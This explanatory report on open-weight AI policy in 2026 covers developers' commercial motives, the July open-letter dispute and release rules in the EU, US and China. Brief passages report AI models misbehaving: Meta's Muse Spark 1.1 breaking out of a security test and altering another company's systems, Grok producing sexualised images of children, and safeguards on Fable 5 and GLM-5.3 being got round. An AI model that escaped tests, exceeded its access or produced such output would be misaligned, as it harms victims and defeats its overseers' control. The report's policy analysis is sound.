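Stories about individual releases often have a narrower focus. When GLM-5.3 came out, an Axios headline called it "nearly as good at hacking", and AsiaOne's later headline was about a Chinese model carrying out complex cyberattacks. The Next Web's headline on GLM-5.2 said that open-weight AI had caught up on capability but not on safety. Business coverage of similar models has focused on low prices and growing use. These examples are not a systematic sample, but they show how readers could form quite different impressions of open models. Those who read the security stories may hear little about privacy or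 price, and those who read the business stories little about misuse.

The public's view is also hard to measure, because a pollster who wants to ask about open weights must first explain what they are, and the explanation can shape the answer. Consider two invented questions:

- "Should companies be allowed to share their AI models so that anyone can study and improve them?"
- "Should companies be allowed to release AI models that criminals can alter and nobody can take back?"

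Both questions describe publishing weights, but the first would probably get far more support. A fairer question would include the benefits, the risks, and the alternative, in which one company controls access. It would also specify the kind of model, since someone might welcome an open model that diagnoses plant diseases on a phone and oppose one that can break into a company's network.

Surveys of people who work with AI cannot replace such a poll. The developers who told Mozilla that they used open models may have chosen them for their price while still worrying about misuse. Misuse can also harm people who never chose to use an open model.

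### Openness and closure as shortcuts

Treating openness as evidence of safety makes more sense for software than for model weights, though some people do it for models too. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that simply applying arguments about open-source software to advanced AI could undermine the specialised rules that open-weight models need.

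Published weights let outsiders test a model, but nobody may do so, and the tests may find problems. Anyone could already download GLM-5.3 when outside testers reported how well it could carry out attacks. Outsiders need more than the weights to check a developer's own claims. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only IBM published enough code and detail for others to repeat its risk tests.

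A developer's control over a closed model does not guarantee that the model is safe. xAI kept the weights of its best Grok models private and still received an F for current harms. According to the Future of Life Institute, researchers found in early 2026 that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 of children. xAI could have stopped this on its own service but was slow to do so. It first blamed its users and later announced restrictions on Grok's account on X, but investigators found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

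Monitoring can fail even when it detects a threat. The institute cites news reports that twelve OpenAI employees saw signs of imminent violence in one user's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police. The user opened a second account, which the company did not detect, and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge eight months after the ban. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised, and the company relaxed its criteria for contacting the police. Keeping the model closed gave OpenAI a chance to intervene, whereas no company would have seen the conversations if the user had run a downloaded model.

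## How should a developer's commercial interest affect trust in its claims?

Many public statements about open weights favor the speaker's own business. Mistral, which makes open models, told Axios that such models keep a few companies from deciding what is safe for everyone. Companies that sell access to closed models tend to stress the dangers of publishing weights, while companies that sell chips, rent out servers or publish models tend to stress the benefits. In July 2026 both groups made their case to the American government within a few days of each other, and critics accused both of presenting a business interest as a principle.

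### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available through its own service on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The model came close to the best American ones on many tests and cost much less. Within days, Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

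On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the American government might restrict Chinese models. In 2025 officials had considered several ways to do so, including putting Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their models without a licence. Colleagues who wanted lighter regulation had blocked these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left. The next day the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused Chinese companies of stealing from American models through distillation and said "we have the ability to sanction them", as Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported. The White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. It also defended open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*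 (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. The company did not explain how that framework would work.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and about 20 others published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the original signatories, and Anthropic never signed. OpenAI and Google added their names over the weekend, and the list soon reached 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

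On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States. He argued that this danger did not depend on whether such a government published its weights, since the worst case might be a model trained in secret for an army. His second fear was misuse in hacking and biology, where he thought open models probably did carry more risk.

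### Where Amodei and the signatories disagree

| Question | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Do open weights widen access? | Yes, because start-ups and universities can build on models they could not afford to train | Yes |
| Do they strengthen competition? | Yes, among developers, cloud firms, chip makers and makers of applications | Yes, "at least for some use cases" |
| Do they give customers more control? | Yes, over their data and their choice of supplier | Yes |
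| Do they carry distinct risks? | Yes, because the developer loses control and altered copies are hard to trace | Yes, because safeguards and monitoring are difficult and nobody can withdraw the weights |
| Should governments ban them? | No | No |
| Does openness make safeguards easier to build? | Yes, because more people can find flaws and develop protections | Not necessarily, and the opposite is at least as likely |
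| Does wide access help defenders? | Yes, they need models comparable to those of attackers | It may help attackers more, especially in biology |
| When should protections apply? | When they address "real and demonstrated harms" | After mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models before release |

The two sides agree on more than the argument in the press suggested. Amodei even calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

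On safeguards, the signatories rely on the argument that more people examining a model will find more flaws. Amodei objects that openness does not necessarily help, but the signatories made a weaker claim, that openness is possibly "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Their argument that defenders need capable models could also be right even if attackers gained more overall. But they described at length how open models help defenders and said little about how they help attackers, so a reader could easily think the signatories were claiming that openness necessarily helps.

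Amodei gives the example of a weaponized virus, which could take years to defend against. His doubt is better founded for that case than for software.

The main practical disagreement is about timing. Waiting for demonstrated harm may be reasonable for a closed service, but it is a poor policy for a very capable open model, because nobody can recall it after release.

Both sides also ask for policies that would help their own businesses. The signatories want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, which Nvidia, AMD and several other signatories sell. Amodei wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, both of which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

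### The accusations of self-interest

Pietsch (2025) reports that David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". As Fortune (2026) explains the charge, Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to adopt strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and so gets rid of start-ups and open models.

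In July 2026 Sacks widened the accusation to both leading closed laboratories. An anonymous source close to the administration also told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories "or their allies" brought officials an idea for banning open models. The source did not identify the laboratories, so the claim is weak evidence against any one of them.

A company that sells access to closed models has a financial motive to favor restrictions on open ones, because it is worth less if its customers can get nearly the same thing from a cheap host. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. But Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that restrictions might also hurt closed developers, because fewer people might use AI if it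 were more expensive.

Sacks has a background in the industry as a venture capitalist. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, say they sold large parts of their AI investments, but Gizmodo reports that people still question his position.

The supporters of open weights face a similar accusation. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when there are more models and more companies using them. Shepard makes this point in a report on the letter, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026). Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell University, adds in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that Nvidia is safer when the work is spread over many companies, none of them large enough to design its own chips.

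Other companies also make money from products and services related to their free models. IBM sells consulting and software to people who use its Granite models, while Alibaba and Google can use models to attract customers to their cloud services. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* therefore calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) says Meta may have returned to open weights in August 2026 to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

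Academics have a stake too, so listening only to people with nothing to gain would exclude almost everyone. Artzi, for example, calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. He also works for Google DeepMind, which he discloses, and says he wrote the post only as a professor.

### Why a motive does not refute a claim

A developer's commercial interest in a claim does not make the claim false. Suppose Nvidia claims that publishing a certain model would help defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic claims that it would not. Each company gains if people believe its claim, but the claims can't both be false because one denies the other.

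A motive does make a company's word weaker evidence, and a little probability theory shows by how much. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, judged before the company makes it. Let a be the chance that the company would make the claim if it were true, and b the chance that it would make the claim if it were false. After hearing the claim, a listener should put its probability at

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

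This table starts from p = 50% and uses invented values for a and b.

| Kind of claim | a | b | Probability after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable, and nobody can check it | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Profitable, but outsiders can check it | 95% | 30% | 76% |
| Costly to the company | 60% | 10% | 86% |

In the first row, the company would say much the same thing whether or not the claim is true. Its statement is therefore almost no evidence, and the listener should rely on whatever other evidence there is. The probability that the claim is true falls below 50% only if the company is more likely to make the claim when it is false, and an ordinary profit motive does not have that effect.

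Companies with a commercial interest in a claim often have the best information about it. For example, Anthropic can see how criminals use its models, which few outsiders can do. It had a commercial reason to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous, but its measurements were consistent with those of the American government's testers.

Outside tests gave less support to Moonshot's description of Kimi K3. The company called the model comparable to the best American ones, but Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that British and American government tests suggested it was closer to six months behind in hacking. Moonshot's claim may have been more accurate for other abilities. In both cases, outsiders could check the developer's claims because they had access to the model.

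### Cost, consistency and verification

An outsider can ask how much revenue a company risks by making a claim. Signing the July letter risked very little, because no signatory promised to publish any weights. Google and OpenAI could sign it and keep selling closed models. Publishing a strong model risks more, since other companies can then host it and take some of the sales.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to work on its safety controls, but the delay by itself is weak evidence that it gave anything up for safety. Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, and RedMonk thinks that delays across the industry are now more often for commercial reasons than for safety. Z.ai may still have used the time well.

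A company's claim is also more credible if the company kept to it when its interests changed. A company can change its policy honestly, because a new model may be more dangerous than the last or a new safeguard may work better. But a company that first warns about the dangers of openness just as it starts charging for access needs to offer more evidence. If a company's interests have always matched its claim, repeating the claim for years doesn't show that the company would keep to it if those interests changed.

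Finally, outsiders can ask whether anyone else can verify the claim. In the dispute over distillation, they can't. American officials said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's model on a large scale. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected such accusations and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, told DW that much of K3's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources.

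Critics also called Anthropic an awkward accuser because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement has no bearing on whether Moonshot copied the model, though it may make Anthropic's complaint look hypocritical. The relevant evidence is in Anthropic's records of requests and Moonshot's records of training. Until one of the companies shows its records to an independent investigator, outsiders have little reason to be confident about how much Moonshot copied.

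### OpenAI and Meta change their terms

| Company | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Withheld GPT-2, then published it in 2019 | GPT-3 closed in 2020; gpt-oss open in 2025, with its best models still closed |
| Meta | Published Llama from 2023 | Muse Spark closed in spring 2026; Muse Spark Open published in October, with Muse Wonder closed |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (2025) nearly unrestricted | Kimi K3 (2026) requires large hosting businesses to sign a contract |
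| Alibaba | Published most Qwen models | Best models closed from September 2025; Qwen3.8-Max published in 2026 with commercial limits |
| Anthropic | Claude closed | Claude closed |

OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model in 2018. In 2019 it withheld the full GPT-2 because it feared, among other things, that people would use the model to flood the internet with spam. It published the full weights nine months later. OpenAI was not yet selling access to its language models, so the delay protected no sales, although the warning brought the model a lot of attention. The delay is therefore fairly good evidence that the company was worried, but not that GPT-2 was dangerous, which people could judge better once they had the weights.

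OpenAI began selling access to its models with GPT-3, and from then on it had both safety and commercial reasons to keep its best models closed. An outsider can separate these motives by looking for a case where they would lead to different decisions. GPT-3 is now such a case. Anyone can download far more capable models, so publishing GPT-3's weights would add very little risk, but OpenAI has kept them closed. Trade secrets, legal caution or lack of interest would explain this better than fear of misuse.

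The gpt-oss release was a real change for OpenAI, but it put fairly little revenue at risk because the model was weaker than those OpenAI sold. OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss fell short of a dangerous level still deserves some trust, mostly because outsiders can test it.

OpenAI's behaviour in July is harder to interpret. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". Days later, the company signed a letter supporting such models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as trying to take both sides, since he also wanted the government to have the tools to slow AI development. The positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the signatories oppose "premature" restrictions and OpenAI can decide for itself which restrictions are premature. Its signature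 is therefore a poor guide to what it will do.

Meta made openness central to its public image with Llama. In spring 2026 it kept Muse Spark closed, saying the model was "not suitable for open sourcing", according to RedMonk. Meta signed the letter in July, and in August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* reports that Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 alongside the essay, five days after launching that model with closed weights.

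Meta kept the promise about nine weeks later with Muse Spark Open, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) agreed that it was the strongest American open model by a wide margin, though still behind the best Chinese ones. But Meta's best models, announced in *Muse Wonder* (2026), stayed closed.

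*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret. Meta needs to explain why secrecy about the best models would be dangerous at OpenAI but acceptable at Meta. Its record fits the commercial explanation well, since it has been keenest on openness when it was trying to catch up. The record would also fit a policy of publishing only models that are behind the frontier, which could be sensible for safety, but Zuckerberg argues for something broader in his essay.

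Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, which could explain why it now considered a Muse Spark model fit to publish. It also reported that the model met the thresholds in its safety framework. Outsiders can test the model's refusals on a downloaded copy, but they also need the full evaluation report to judge whether Meta looked hard enough for severe risks. On the day of release, Meta said only that the report would be "available soon".

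### Moonshot and Alibaba charge the largest users

Moonshot has tightened its terms as its models have improved. The licence for Kimi K2 let people do almost anything, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps a similar rule and adds that a business selling access to the model needs a separate agreement once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in twelve months. Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", because it applies to almost every cloud company that resells models.

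On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven providers were already offering K3 on OpenRouter, and most charged the same as Moonshot (Willison, 2026). Hosts of earlier open models, by contrast, competed fiercely on price. The licence may be one reason for the difference, though one day of prices is too little evidence to be sure. If hosts pay Moonshot for the right to sell K3, publishing the weights costs Moonshot much less than it seems to. The release also let other companies serve customers when Moonshot was short of computing power.

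None of this makes Moonshot dishonest. It published the weights on the date it had promised, and Willison credits it for calling K3 "open weight" instead of "open source". A hospital that runs K3 for its own staff owes Moonshot nothing. But anyone who expects the next Kimi model to be just as open is relying on Moonshot's business plan, which has already changed once.

Alibaba began shifting away from open weights with Qwen3-Max in September 2025, and it released three closed models within three days in spring 2026, according to Jordamøn (2026). However, it continued to publish smaller models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Alibaba also began charging for Qwen Code, its programming tool, at about the time it closed its larger models.

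In summer 2026 Alibaba published Qwen3.8 in two sizes. The 27-billion-parameter version has a standard open-source software licence, while the 2.4-trillion-parameter Max version has commercial limits. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* describes the small model as a way to win customers. Developers build on it for free, but if their business grows and they need Max, they eventually reach a $50 million threshold and must either negotiate with Alibaba or move to its paid service.

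This strategy gives Alibaba a good reason to make the small model useful, which anyone can check, but much less reason to explain how it made either model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the Max version's training data and methods as undisclosed. People who have tested the small Qwen on a task can trust it for that task without trusting Alibaba's motives, but they have to rely on Alibaba's account of anything it has not published.

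American companies have adopted similar terms. In late 2025 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said of an expensive model, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later Amazon published Ergo. Its contract requirement for hosting companies starts at $20 million, as Moonshot's does.

### Anthropic's untested consistency

Amodei says he has held his views on open weights for many years, and nothing in the July dispute contradicts that. But Anthropic has sold closed models throughout, so its warnings have always aligned with its commercial interest. Nobody yet knows what the company would say about open weights if it fell behind and needed them to attract developers, as Meta did.

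Some of Anthropic's claims go against its commercial interest. In his reply, Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but he opposed one anyway, arguing that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Refusing to sign the letter also left Anthropic isolated, when it had little to lose by joining its two main rivals. These are reasons to believe that it was not simply saying whatever would help it most at the time.

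A developer can oppose a ban on American businesses' use of open models and still support other rules that would hurt its competitors. Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, including Anthropic's own, with an exemption for less capable models made by start-ups and universities. Anthropic had also supported a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests every six months and penalize companies that broke the rules, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. Such rules would cost Anthropic money. Sacks could reply that a company worth $965 billion can pay for tests more easily than a small developer with an equally capable open model, and the exemption would not help that developer.

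The case for testing does not depend on Anthropic's good faith. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* also argues for testing all AI models instead of banning Chinese ones. Amodei says that tests should decide whether open models carry more risk, so the results could prove him wrong. Anthropic's commercial interest would be a serious problem if it ran the tests itself, but government testers have already examined several open models without relying on its word.

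The statement that Anthropic has never advocated a ban is harder to check. The company's published positions support the statement, but outsiders cannot see what its staff or allies have told officials in private. Anthropic could make Amodei's praise of harmless open models more convincing by openly releasing an old version of Claude that open models have long surpassed. This would reveal some of the company's methods but probably lose it few sales.

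## What conditions do laws and proposals set for open releases?

The European Union already requires a form of the mandatory tests that Amodei wants. Developers of the largest models must evaluate them for serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights. The United States has only a voluntary review, which does not cover open models. China mainly regulates services that companies offer to the public.

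### What the European Union waives

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the Union, wherever it is based. It waives some duties if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model.

| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
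|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks | No | No | Yes |
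| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and hacking | No | No | Yes |

The summary of training content stays compulsory because, as the Act's preamble observes, an open release may reveal little about the data.

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the waiver. Guidelines from the European Commission, which enforces these rules, exclude licences that make some commercial users sign a separate agreement. The licences for Kimi K3 and Amazon's Ergo both include such a term for large hosting businesses, so their developers probably have to produce the same documents as the developer of a closed model.

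The waiver does not cover models with systemic risk, which roughly means models that match the abilities of the most advanced ones and could do large-scale harm. Publishing such a model's weights does not show regulators whether the developer looked for dangerous abilities. The preamble adds that regulators especially need early notice of a planned open release, because compliance may be harder for the developer once the weights are out.

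The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. A common estimate of this figure is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the larger Olmo 3, that gives 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is 12% of the threshold. DeepSeek's R1 was built on a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training that earlier model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, yet R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. The threshold is easy to apply, but it can miss a capable model that was trained efficiently. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer above it can try to show that its model is not one.

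These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but if the weights have been published, the order would remove only the copies that the developer and cooperative websites control.

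A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, because developers can hardly monitor weights after publishing them. Companies that follow the code give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office but may not have to publish them. Mistral, which reportedly promised to follow the code, could therefore comply without having the public framework that the Future of Life Institute looked for.

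Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties if the change significantly alters the model's abilities or risks. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. A person who spends $1,200 removing GLM-5.3's refusals uses far less than that, so the rules for model developers will rarely apply to people who strip safeguards.

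### American policy since 2024

In 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and asked for advice on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, replied in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions, or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and act if the marginal risk became too high.

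In its last days, the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. The rule excluded published weights, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Trump administration cancelled Biden's reporting order in January 2025 and announced in May that it would scrap the export rule.

The US AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, moved American policy from tolerating open models to promoting them. It left the choice between an open and a closed release to the developer and proposed giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power. CFG notes that the US government now sees open weights as having "geostrategic value".

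By 2026 the government was more worried about hacking. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that on 2 June President Trump signed an order telling the Treasury and two security agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies can then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licence or permit, as the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out, so formally no test result blocks a release.

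Officials showed the resulting framework to selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

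That exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported for the Daily Signal that officials at the same meeting told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan as saying that an open model might face review after a jump in ability. Developers cannot easily prepare for this because the government has not published the framework, which CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found was still secret in September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that only big companies have read the rules and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

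### The debate over Chinese models

A voluntary review would have little effect on Chinese developers even if it covered open models, because they have no reason to seek Washington's favour. Besides the sanctions Bessent threatened, American officials have considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) also mentions a proposed official warning against using Chinese models.

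*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. It describes a narrower American response, consisting of bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

In November the Commerce Department restricted access to computing power instead, barring Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, as the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) announced. The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not stop an American company from downloading Kimi K3.

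### The June order and GLM-5.2

The government's strongest action so far was against a closed model. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

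Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is for vetted security partners. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests.

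Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But if its comparison is right, the marginal risk from that weakness was close to zero, and the order kept foreigners from something they could get from a Chinese company. The government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order. In *Alert*, an article in the security trade press, Sivesind (2026) concludes from this that restricting a closed model does not stop its abilities from spreading. Sivesind argues that the order left American defenders without their best tool while anyone could download a model that found flaws about as well as Mythos.

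The comparison with Mythos is too generous to GLM-5.2. It rests partly on a test by the company Semgrep of one common flaw, in which a website lets users open other people's records. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, ahead of the 32–37% for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Code's scores are not results for Mythos, and in CAISI's later tests GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. So in June the order did withhold something that the open model could not provide.

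It could not have done so for long, because by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5. A permanent order would have gained roughly five months. It might have gained slightly more if Chinese developers learn by distilling American models, as American officials allege, because blocking foreign users makes distillation harder. But the order also took the model away from defenders everywhere, at least until the government began making exceptions.

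Lawfare rejects the claims that the United States can stay ahead by denying its models to rivals and that it must go without rules at home because China will have none. The June episode supports Lawfare on the first point, but whether Lawfare is right on the second depends partly on what China requires.

### What Chinese authorities require

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, whether the underlying model is open or closed, but not research that isn't offered to the public. A provider must keep its service's output within the state's limits on speech, respect intellectual property and protect users' data. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

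These duties arise from running a service, so the measures set no separate test for publishing weights. They still affect open models, because a company that trains one model for both its Chinese app and a public download has a reason to build the censorship into the weights. Özcan and colleagues criticise the rules for focusing more on conventional concerns such as content than on the unexpected abilities of advanced AI. A developer could comply with the rules without measuring how well its model can hack.

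Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Tse and colleagues point out that someone who runs an open model at home can omit the labels.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, gives more specific advice in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not legally binding. The committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and duties that come with a downloaded model, and state which uses they prohibit.

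### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that a model's degree of openness should depend on how safe it has proved to be. Özcan and colleagues complain that one company can now publish what another considers too dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because it might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek published, with few restrictions, an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody was applying the same test to both models.

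Under the proposal, a release would go through these steps:

1. Government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry, set risk thresholds and publish the methods for testing against them.
2. The developer tests its model and makes a safety case, which links a precise claim to the evidence for it.
3. If the model stays below the thresholds, the developer can publish the weights.
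4. If the model exceeds them but would clearly benefit science, vetted researchers can download it, or use it in a closed environment that hides the weights.
5. If no form of access is safe enough, the developer keeps the model to itself.

Medical researchers already apply for access to genetic databases in much the same way. But if vetted researchers can download a model's weights, the weights can leak. Meta gave the first Llama only to approved applicants in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. For a model above the danger threshold, one leak would let anyone get the weights, so the closed environment is safer, though it costs the developer more to run.

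To reach developers abroad, the proposal relies on the international network of safety institutes to agree on common thresholds. Özcan and colleagues admit that the institutes have different priorities. The institutes can share methods, but none could stop a foreign company from publishing weights. The proposal would work best where a government wrote the thresholds into law, or where large customers refused models that did not meet them.

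### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI published a testing procedure that a company could follow without waiting for its government. The company tests its own model by first making it as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then comparing the result with closed models and existing tools.

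Tse and colleagues ask the developer to weigh four things: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what an altered copy could do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Under their proposal, a release is unacceptable if the first three create more risk than society could withstand. A model that is too dangerous to release today could therefore become acceptable in two years if hospitals and power companies improved their defences.

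| Zone | What the developer has found | What happens to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously altered copies | The developer publishes the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures | The developer releases the model in stages or restricts access |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line", such as one for biological threats | The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

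How much testing the framework calls for depends on how advanced the model is. Models more capable than the best closed models need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while models well behind the frontier need only simple checks.

The framework describes the tests well but leaves the final judgment to the developer. It gives no formula for combining the four factors, and nobody outside the company has to agree that a model is yellow rather than red. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but an independent reviewer should have decided whether the risk from altered copies of it was tolerable.

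The framework is voluntary, but a leading Chinese developer helped write it, so other Chinese companies cannot easily dismiss it as an American attempt to hold them back.

### Mandatory testing of every capable model

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes making the voluntary US review a legal requirement for both open and closed models. The government would oversee the assessments before and after release, and a model that failed would be illegal in the United States.

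MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that publishing weights is a business decision that doesn't affect whether a model needs testing. In the summer of 2026, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 broke out of a security test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta then promised to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy says it would make little sense to excuse the new version from tests that the old one needed.

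MacCarthy does not say what score would count as failure, or whether the threshold would be absolute or marginal. The proposal cannot work until someone settles both.

One objection is that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. That is true, but it does not show that we can learn much about altered copies by testing the original model. A better answer is to test altered copies before release, as Tse and colleagues propose, so that a model would pass only if it stayed below the limit without its safeguards.

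### The cost to small developers

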